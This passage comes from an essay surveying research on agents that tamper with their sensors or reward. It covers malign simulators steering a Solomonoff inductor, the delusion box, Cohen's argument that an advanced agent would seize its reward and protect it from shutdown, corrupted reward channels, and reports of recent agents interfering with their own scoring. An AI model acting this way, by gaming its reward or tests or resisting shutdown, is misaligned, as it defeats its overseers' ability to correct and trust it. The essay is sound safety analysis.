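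Wyeth disputes part of this, because a complete hypothesis has to specify when the simulators interfere, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. As those moments pass without interference, the ones that remain are rarer and take more bits to describe. By the earlier result about $D(t)$, Dai's claim can't hold forever if the true law is computable, though the simulators' weight may shrink extremely slowly. Wyeth accepts that the fear of simulators could affect predictions for many years, particularly around important moments.

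Another reviewer of Xu's essay thought something in the argument was wrong because Solomonoff induction is guaranteed, given enough data, to predict as well as any computable predictor in any computable world. Simulators who want to keep their influence must therefore keep predicting accurately, which leaves them no influence to use. By the reviewer's reasoning, the problem should go away if the inductor receives enough data before anyone queries it.

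The reviewer also saw that the guarantees don't cover worlds that respond to the inductor's own outputs, as the rigged sensor did. The reviewer therefore blames how Solomonoff induction handles worlds that contain it, and thinks a method that handled such worlds properly would probably be safe from simulators too. A defender of the argument answered that the simulators can wait to lie until an important decision on which no correction will arrive in time. That seems right, and it applies even when the world is computable, because nobody can calculate how much data would be enough.

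#### One wrong prediction may be enough

The finite error bound restricts the simulators. Suppose their programs start with $2^{100}$ times the weight of the honest program, every program is deterministic, and no other programs matter. Each wrong bet then eliminates at least half of the total weight, so the simulators can make the robot bet wrongly at most 100 times. If they caused all 100 wrong bets in a single year, the robot would be wrong about one in every $10^{15}$ bits from the camera.

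These predictions are excellent by ordinary standards, but the bound counts errors without weighing the harm they do, and the simulators choose when to make them. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gives the example of an AI that expects something wonderful to happen if it replaces itself with a program the simulators designed, and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI makes the replacement. The next percept contradicts the prediction, but the program that might have learned from the error has already been replaced.

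Simulators can tell a long lie with no greater penalty than a short one. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (Taylor, 2017) describes people who ask an inductor what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, because they want to read the text now. The simulators can supply a million bits of false text, perhaps a manipulative message, and nothing counts as an error until the real text arrives a year later. The first bit that differs then eliminates the simulators' program, so the whole message counts as only one wrong prediction.

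Threats can work without any error, as the dogmatic prior did when it kept the robot at its dock, but they don't require anyone to choose an unusual reference machine.

Wyeth accepts the logic but lists what it requires. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, since pointing to a very late time may take too many bits. That life must care about influencing other universes, have a lot of spare computing power, and perhaps reach an agreement with rival simulators. The robot's universe must be computable and preferably simple. The robot must also work out what the simulators want, or it can't obey them. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. The list makes that guess reasonable, but Xu's argument needs only one simple universe in which the requirements hold, so several of them could fail for most universes without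 weakening the argument much.

### Penalising long computations

The most direct remedy is to penalize programs for their running time. The speed prior, which Xu discusses, adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length. A program that simulates a universe for $10^{100}$ steps would get a penalty of about 332 bits. This matters when $K(S)+o$ is 128 bits, but it is small compared with a saving of 3,872 bits. The penalty also applies to the honest program, which simulates a universe too.

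A stricter version considers only programs up to some length that finish within some time limit. A commenter on Wyeth's post who favours this version points out that it keeps a finite error bound relative to every efficient predictor on the list. Another commenter replies that the bound gives no protection, since a predictor with its own goals can stay well within it and carefully choose when to make its few errors. A strict limit also excludes full simulations of our universe, so the remaining programs are shortcuts, whose behaviour in new situations is harder to predict.

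Another reason Taylor doubts that time penalties will work is that a hypothesis can use abstract reasoning about how likely the aliens are and what they would write, instead of simulating them. Such a hypothesis may be both short and fast. A reader asked how a program could predict what the aliens would write without simulating them, and the discussion didn't settle this. Taylor says neural networks are probably safe if each computational step has its own parameters, because every extra step then makes the description longer. Most practical networks, however, reuse their parameters.

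Xu suggests making the reference machine unpredictable, for example by deriving it from precise historical data. Simulators who can't tell which machine the robot's makers will use can't specialise in it. By Xu's guesses, this would remove 20 to 30 bits of their advantage, as long as reconstructing the history is difficult in their universe.

### Making the predictor part of the world

The other remedies target the term $c$. If the simulators win because a hypothesis that describes the real physics must also specify where the observer is, one could build that location into the method. Taylor considers an inductor that assumes from the start that it is an inductor somewhere in a physical universe. This removes the anthropic advantage but leads to what she calls simulation warfare. Aliens can build large numbers of inductors, feed them the same data as the real one, and follow the data with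 a false continuation. Most inductors with that history would then belong to aliens, so an inductor that treats itself as typical of that group will predict the continuation the aliens chose.

Giving simulated inductors less weight wouldn't help, because the aliens could use real planets as "zoos", with hidden machines to influence what the real people there write. Taylor next considers weighting each inductor by how much of the universe its decisions affect, since a zoo planet controls very little. But this requires knowing which parts of the universe are important before doing any induction, and the aliens could exploit any mistake. She is pessimistic about this approach.

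In a reply to Taylor, Kosoy divides the problem into two tiers. A designer first has to give the honest hypothesis a weight comparable to that of the simulators' hypothesis, and then make the agent act cautiously where the two disagree. Caution alone is not enough, because the honest hypothesis may have too little weight to be considered. Suppose the robot takes an action only if it is acceptable under every hypothesis with a weight of at least one in a billion. The honest hypothesis then affects the decision only if it is within about 30 bits of the simulators', and in the example above it was 3,872 bits behind.

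Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Kosoy's attempt at the first tier. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than one, and that the agent judges a policy by its worst case within the set. The agent can therefore learn something about a world that it can't describe completely. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel drop the assumption that hypotheses are about percepts. Each of their hypotheses is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of various programs.

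They then define the bridge transform, which determines which programs a universe is running. Roughly, a universe runs a program if a different output would have required a different physical state. For example, if a calculator displays the product of two large numbers, a different product would have meant a different display, so the universe runs that multiplication. The test needs sets of distributions, because with ordinary probabilities it counts almost every program as always running.

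The agent locates itself in the world by determining on which inputs the universe runs the agent's own source code. The same transform does this for every hypothesis, so no hypothesis needs to include its own bridge. The honest physics hypothesis therefore no longer carries the extra length $c$, and the simulators lose the saving that made their program shorter. A universe in which they run the agent's code is still possible, but that hypothesis is now weighed against the others by how simple its laws are.

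The change also affects more ordinary tampering. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the robot's camera and every pixel turns black. An all-black frame is easy to describe in terms of percepts, so for Solomonoff induction, "when the frame turns black, the laws of physics change" is only a few bits longer than "the laws stay the same". In physical terms, a towel over one particular lens is complicated to describe, so a law that makes an exception for it is long. Kosoy and Appel consider the physical approach the rational one, because covering a camera shouldn't cast doubt on physics.

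Kosoy and Appel argue that a few thousand extra bits for a bridge can hurt practical algorithms much more than the ideal one, whose error bound is finite. For example, an agent that can learn a password only by guessing needs time that grows exponentially with the password's length. They add that data which quickly eliminate bad predictors may take far longer to separate two good ones, and that a 500-bit disadvantage is too much when a malign hypothesis is among them.

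The theory is unfinished. Kosoy and Appel developed it for finite sets and a fixed time limit, and did not prove that their agent learns faster than a dualistic one. They also assume that the agent can trust its memory and its computer, because they see no way to guarantee learning otherwise, so the theory doesn't cover the forged records described in the last section. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy says that some dualistic agents might discover physicalism as one of their own hypotheses. AIXI can't, because such a hypothesis has to include the agent's source code, and no finite program computes AIXI.

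In a later review of the proposal, Kosoy named its monotonicity principle as the strongest objection to it. Under this principle, an agent can never consider it worse for the universe to run one more computation. It therefore can't prefer that a mind in pain not exist, although most people have such preferences. Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion, but that the theory was still her best guess about how a predictor that is part of the world should reason.

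## When does the possibility of tampering change what an agent should do?

The possibility of tampering usually makes very little difference to what an agent should do. Suppose the agent values every possible future between 0, the worst, and 1, the best. Let $w$ be the weight of a tampering hypothesis, and let $V_N(a)$ and $V_T(a)$ be the values of action $a$ with normal sensors and with the tampering. If there are no other hypotheses, the expected value of $a$ is

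$$(1-w)V_N(a)+wV_T(a)=V_N(a)+w\,[V_T(a)-V_N(a)]$$

The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the tampering hypothesis shifts the expected value by at most $w$. For the camera that starts a replay at reading $T$, $w$ is about $2^{-40}$, so the shift is at most about $9\times10^{-13}$.

Suppose the robot guarding the corridor can ask an engineer to inspect its camera, and each inspection lowers its utility by 0.001 on a scale from 0 for the worst future to 1 for the best. Even if an inspection would turn the worst future into the best whenever somebody has tampered with the camera, it is worthwhile only if the probability of tampering is above 0.001. If that probability were $2^{-40}$, the loss from inspecting would have to be about a billion times smaller for the inspection to be worthwhile.

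### When a small weight still matters

If two actions are almost equally good with normal sensors, a tiny weight $w$ on tampering can reverse the choice between them. The reversal matters little, because an agent that ignores the tampering hypothesis still picks the best action for normal sensors. It can lose value only if the tampering is real, so its expected loss is at most $w$.

The calculation breaks down if the stakes have no upper limit. A short program can specify an exponential tower of a hundred tens. Suppose that under one hypothesis, a robot receives that many points for letting a stranger open its casing, and the hypothesis has odds of $2^{-60}$ relative to "normal". Even at those odds, the reward is large enough to outweigh every ordinary consideration. A slightly longer program can specify a far larger reward, because the largest number that $n$ bits can describe grows much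 faster than $2^n$. The expected value of an action may then be infinite or undefined. Capping the reward at each step and discounting later steps solves the mathematical problem, but somebody has to choose the cap.

The weight may also not be small. $2^{-40}$ depends on the choice of reference machine, and the odds of a replay are even on the machine $V$ described earlier. If the universal prior is malign, the simulators' programs could hold most of the weight. Ordinary evidence can also raise the probability. If burglars have covered one camera in fifty in similar buildings, and the robot's string includes this fact, the robot might reasonably give tampering a probability of 2%. An inspection that carries a penalty of 0.001 could then be well worth making.

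A moderate weight on tampering matters more when a decision can't be undone. Suppose tampering has a probability of 1%, and the robot is about to unlock a door because the camera shows a familiar face. If a mistake would lose one day's value out of a thousand days, the expected loss from unlocking is 0.00001 of the total value. The inspection would lose 0.001, so it isn't worth doing. If a mistake would let a thief take everything, the expected loss is 0.01, ten times the loss from inspecting, so the inspection is worth doing.

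### Tampering without any doubt

So far the question has been whether somebody else has tampered with the sensors. An agent that can act may also consider tampering with them itself, even if it is certain that they work perfectly.

Suppose the robot earns 1 point for every frame that shows a clean corridor. If it sweeps the floor, 90% of the frames look clean. If it tapes a photograph of a clean corridor over the lens, all of them do. A robot with a good model of the camera can predict this, so it could choose to tape up the photograph even if it gives no weight to the hypothesis that somebody has already tampered with the camera. Better prediction may make tampering more likely, because a robot that was unsure how the photograph would look through the lens might keep sweeping.

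Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), turn this into a thought experiment. They put a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. The world sends an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

They consider the three agent types from the section on altered records and add a goal-seeking agent, which receives utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves that utility. They argue informally and assume that the agent has already explored enough to think the box probably exists.

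The reward-seeking agent uses the box to set its reward to 1 for ever. Let $p$ be the probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, even if every world without a box pays full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

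$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is about 67%. If it yields 0.9, the threshold is about 91%, so an agent that gets more reward from honest work needs to be more confident before it tampers.

The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence. Suppose three observations are enough to show that it has reached its goal, but reaching the goal without the box takes ten actions. The box saves seven steps, and each step saved doubles the value. The agent therefore uses the box if it gives the box a probability above $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%.

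The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself a sequence it can predict perfectly. It can discover the box long before it understands the rest of the world, because the environments with a box have more combined weight than the single true environment. Once it is confident that the box exists, it has no reason to keep making errors about the outside world.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box, because it gains by ruling out environments and learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue that the version of this agent that already knows the true environment will not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

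They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But avoiding the box doesn't make an agent useful or safe. This agent has no preference for a clean corridor, and it might start a fire to learn what happens. It may also prefer to watch a television showing static, because every unpredictable bit rules out more of its deterministic hypotheses.

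#### When the agent can lose its code

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. The agent takes these changes into account when it plans, which AIXI cannot do in the anvil argument. Suppose the only possible change turns the reward-seeking agent into a simpleton that always takes the same action and makes the box show 0. While its code is intact, the agent can use the box to get full reward at every step. It loses reward only if its code is changed, so the best policy for earning reward is also the best for survival.

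This agent can still watch for threats because it has to falsify only its reward, not its other observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents may have to replace everything they observe, which would prevent them from noticing danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box.

An agent that seeks only to survive can also stop learning too early. In one environment, action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it never chooses action 0 again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful.

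### Is the reward about the world or about the number?

The reward-seeking agent cheats because it is defined to maximise a number. Designers might instead want an agent to treat the number as information about what they value. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which learns its goal from observations can never distinguish the message it receives from what that message refers to.

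Suppose a program watches the corridor camera and sends the robot a 1 when the floor looks clean and a 0 when it doesn't. The robot's reward could be a clean corridor (the corridor hypothesis) or whatever number reaches the robot (the number hypothesis). If the camera has always worked, both hypotheses fit all the data.

To find out which hypothesis is right, the robot has to create a situation where their predictions differ, for example by taping the photograph over the lens while the floor is dirty. The corridor hypothesis predicts a reward of 0, but the robot receives a 1. This result favours the number hypothesis, which no experiment could have refuted, because every reward the robot receives is a number that reached it. The robot now also knows how to get a reward of 1 whenever it likes.

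Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Suppose sweeping earns an average of 0.9 points a step, and the experiment takes one step, which the robot expects to earn nothing. If the number hypothesis is true, the robot can earn 1 point at every later step, and otherwise it goes back to sweeping. With probability $p$ for the number hypothesis and $n$ steps left, the experiment increases the expected total by

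$$0.1\,p\,(n-1)-0.9$$

With $p=0.01$, this is positive if more than 901 steps remain. A robot that plans only five steps ahead would keep sweeping. With $p=2^{-40}$, it is positive only if more than about ten trillion steps remain, or roughly 5,000 years at 60 steps a second. The argument therefore works only if the agent is patient and gives a number hypothesis reasonable weight.

The same ambiguity affects punishments. *Reward Function Design* points out that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same to an AI as a penalty for getting caught. If the training process misses the cleverest lies, the data fit the second interpretation better.

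#### Six assumptions

The argument extends from taping over a lens to human survival. In an article for the technology site The Decoder, the paper's authors wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. In a follow-up essay, Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, lists the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

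1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It doesn't start with a large bias against the number hypothesis.
4. Both hypotheses imply that an experiment to tell them apart would cost little.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
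6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game it is possible to win.

The last two assumptions explain how the agent could go from experimenting to taking control. They are that the agent can probably find some way to intervene in its reward, and that people who try to stop it are weaker opponents. Turning the agent off might not help, because it could first build a helper that keeps protecting the reward after the agent is off.

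Designers can try to make one of the assumptions fail. An agent that has only seen chess boards may violate the third, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is much shorter than a description of the Earth, a computer on it, and the memory cell that records who won. Cohen expects this protection to disappear for agents that do useful work in the real world, since they need a model of that world anyway. An agent that plans only a short way ahead can violate the fourth, as the five-step robot did. An agent that has stopped learning would also have nothing to gain from the experiment. The fifth might fail if engineers seal the agent in a room with its human operator and end the episode whenever anyone opens the door.

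For the second assumption, Cohen mentions agents that stay close to human behaviour, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the better actions a human might take instead of always choosing the best. Cohen worries that quantilisers may not be very capable. Cohen also mentions a pessimistic agent that judges actions by their worst plausible results.

Cohen puts the chance that humanity survives advanced AI at no more than 61%, using estimates deliberately biased towards optimism. Of this, 48 percentage points come from people preventing dangerous AI, and only 10 from every dangerous agent happening to violate an assumption. These estimates are personal judgements about laws, companies and future technology, and don't follow from the formal argument.

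#### Does the agent have to want reward?

Critics object most strongly to the step from modelling reward to seeking it. In the discussion of Cohen's essay, one critic compared the agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. A trained agent might likewise understand exactly where its reward comes from and still want a clean corridor.

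Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays each of many new video games fifty times. To do well across all of them, it has to work out what earns points and pursue that, so it must seek reward deliberately, whatever its deeper reason. Critics answer that a human player also tries to score highly but usually doesn't want a score that comes from cheating.

The critics observe that humans don't maximise the brain's reward signals. Cohen says this proves little because humans have many inborn drives besides learning from reward. The critics reply that their theory already includes hard-wired reward circuits, so the objection doesn't apply. Cohen also concedes that the first assumption, as worded, doesn't make clear that the agent must model the origin of its reward.

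Cohen has the better argument about an agent like AIXI, which by definition chooses whatever it predicts will bring the most reward. The critics are right that a trained network's good performance during training can come from more than one motive. The video games show that such a network must sometimes pursue reward, but not that it would do so by tampering with the reward.

### What a corrupted reward can't teach

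A designer might also answer that the 1 the robot received after taping over the lens was a false message, and that a sensible robot would discount it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, examine whether an agent could learn to do this. In their model, each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

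$$\hat R(s)=C_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr)$$

For example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always reads 1.

If corruption can take any form, an agent can't learn the true reward. For every possible world, there is another in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns an average true reward of 0.8 in one, it earns 0.2 in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than an agent that knows which world it is in. They prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. For example, if the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes, it may be in a world where the shower reward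 was real and the cake reward was false.

Because real corruption is seldom so arbitrary, they also study much easier worlds, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, high true rewards are common, and at most two states have false readings. They compare an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that treats it only as evidence about the true reward. In the worst case, both lose almost as much as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, each loses 0.9 points per step in the long run.

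Treating reward as evidence does not by itself protect the more careful agent, because the agent cannot tell which readings are false. After exploring, it settles on a favourite state. In one possible world with the same observed rewards, this state has the lowest true reward, and only two readings need to be false for that to happen. This is a worst case, and an agent whose prior happens to favour the right world can do well.

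#### Looking at one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If the reward it observes in a shower is falsely high, nothing it observes in other states can correct the error. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. A supervisor might evaluate a situation that the agent isn't in, or the agent might learn from stories or from watching an expert's choices.

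Suppose a robot can visit two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room corrupts the readings the robot takes there. The robot observes 0 for the first room and 1 for the second. If it can observe each room's reward only from inside that room, it can rule out just one possibility, that the true rewards are 1 and 0, because then both readings would be false. If it can observe both rewards from both rooms and gets the same answers each time, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other values would mean that both rooms corrupt its readings.

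More generally, suppose the agent's observations are corrupt in at most $q$ states. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. For example, if three states are corrupt, seven states are enough because at least four of them show the correct reward. Under these conditions, the average regret of an agent that treats these observations as evidence falls to zero.

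The guarantee depends on knowing a safe state or a limit on the number of corrupt ones. If every state could be corrupt in the same way, decoupled feedback wouldn't help either. Solomonoff induction doesn't start with such a limit. Suppose a fault in one camera takes 15 bits to describe, so separate faults in four of seven cameras take 60 bits. A saboteur tampering with the cable that all seven share might take only 40 bits, which makes sabotage about a million times more likely than four separate faults. Adding cameras protects the robot much better against accidents than against somebody who can reach them all.

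Cohen raises a related problem with asking a person to judge what the world is really like from a record of the agent's actions and observations. If the actions secretly start another program that helps the agent, but the observations look normal, the person may give a high score. The agent can then learn that the score depends on how things look to an evaluator. Another proposal has the agent judge future plans by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by rewriting that function. Cohen objects that the agent could still gain by feeding the function false observations.

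Choosing at random partly protects an agent from corrupt rewards, without requiring extra data. Suppose a hundred states appear to give a high reward and one of them is corrupt. An agent that searches for the highest reading may go to the corrupt state, while one that picks at random among the hundred chooses it 1% of the time. This works only when truly good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

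### Can the mechanism reveal the difference?

Paul Christiano has asked whether we could detect tampering by looking at how a predictor reached its prediction. Suppose a planner searches for actions that are likely to make the camera show a clean corridor. Sweeping the floor and taping up a photograph can produce identical predicted frames, but a program that simulates the corridor would simulate a clean floor in one case and a taped-up photograph in the other. A person who could examine the simulation would have evidence that isn't in the frames.

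*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains the idea and its main difficulty. ARC hopes that sensor tampering always works by a different mechanism from the normal one, and that a method that needs no more compute than the predictor itself can tell the two apart. A predictor's internal calculations may be much harder to read than a simulation of a room.

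The best example ARC has of a possible problem comes from number theory. Fermat's test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by choosing a smaller number $a$ and checking whether

$$a^n\equiv a \pmod n$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some easily found $a$, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561, which is $3\times11\times17$. It passes because of a coincidence among its factors: 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor, all divide 560.

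Suppose a computer searches for a prime above 100 whose digits add up to 12, using Fermat's test to recognise primes. No such prime exists, because every number whose digits add up to 12 is a multiple of 3. But the search may return 561, which can pass the test. Similarly, a planner could find a way to tamper with the camera if its test for a clean corridor accepts both tampering and cleaning, and tampering is easier.

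Stronger tests can distinguish these numbers from primes. The Rabin–Miller test looks for a number between 1 and $n-1$ whose square leaves remainder 1 when divided by $n$, which can't exist if $n$ is prime. For 561, the test finds 67 while calculating powers of 2, and $67^2=4{,}489=8\times561+1$. ARC knows of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient method can distinguish them.

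But Fermat's test doesn't show how to find a better one. According to ARC, people used it for many years before discovering efficient tests without this weakness in the 1970s. A training process might likewise find a good predictor without finding a way to tell honest predictions from those that depend on tampering. ARC's essay gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

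If no efficient method exists, training an AI to answer questions honestly won't solve the problem, because the AI has no way to work out the honest answer. Studying its internal workings won't either. Some readers found such a predictor hard to imagine, since anything that follows causes and effects in detail should represent the tape somewhere. Christiano agreed that it would be bizarre but wanted an argument that rules it out.

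ARC considers three alternatives. Designers could add so many well-protected sensors that tampering becomes harder than doing the task. They could instead make tampering impossible without deliberate effort, and look for signs of that effort in the system that proposes actions. Or they could try to define what it means for an AI to know that it is tampering, and then check that their AI understands its situation well enough for the definition to apply. The first option is the most concrete, but it leaves people relying on stronger defences against systems that would tamper if they could. And if a reading is defined as whatever ends up in a data centre's records, an AI that gains control of the data centre can rewrite every reading.

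### Present systems

Trained networks probably do not approximate Solomonoff induction closely enough for its odds of tampering to apply to them. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) argue that training a language model approximates the universal prior, and that the model's predictions of the next word or word fragment approximate Solomonoff induction. Their proof treats the trained weights as part of the reference machine, so the weights add nothing to the length of any program. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, this omits 16 billion bits, although a difference of 40 bits is enough to change the odds of tampering by a factor of a trillion. Their theorem also places the model's prior below the universal prior without limiting how far below. The arguments about agents that tamper with their own sensors depend much less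 on this approximation, because an agent only needs to predict that interference will raise its score. In 2025 and 2026, developers and evaluators reported that some AI agents had interfered with their own tests or scoring. An agent that seeks the score for its own sake would behave this way, but so would one that has only learned shortcuts that worked in training, and the two could behave differently when they are not being scored.
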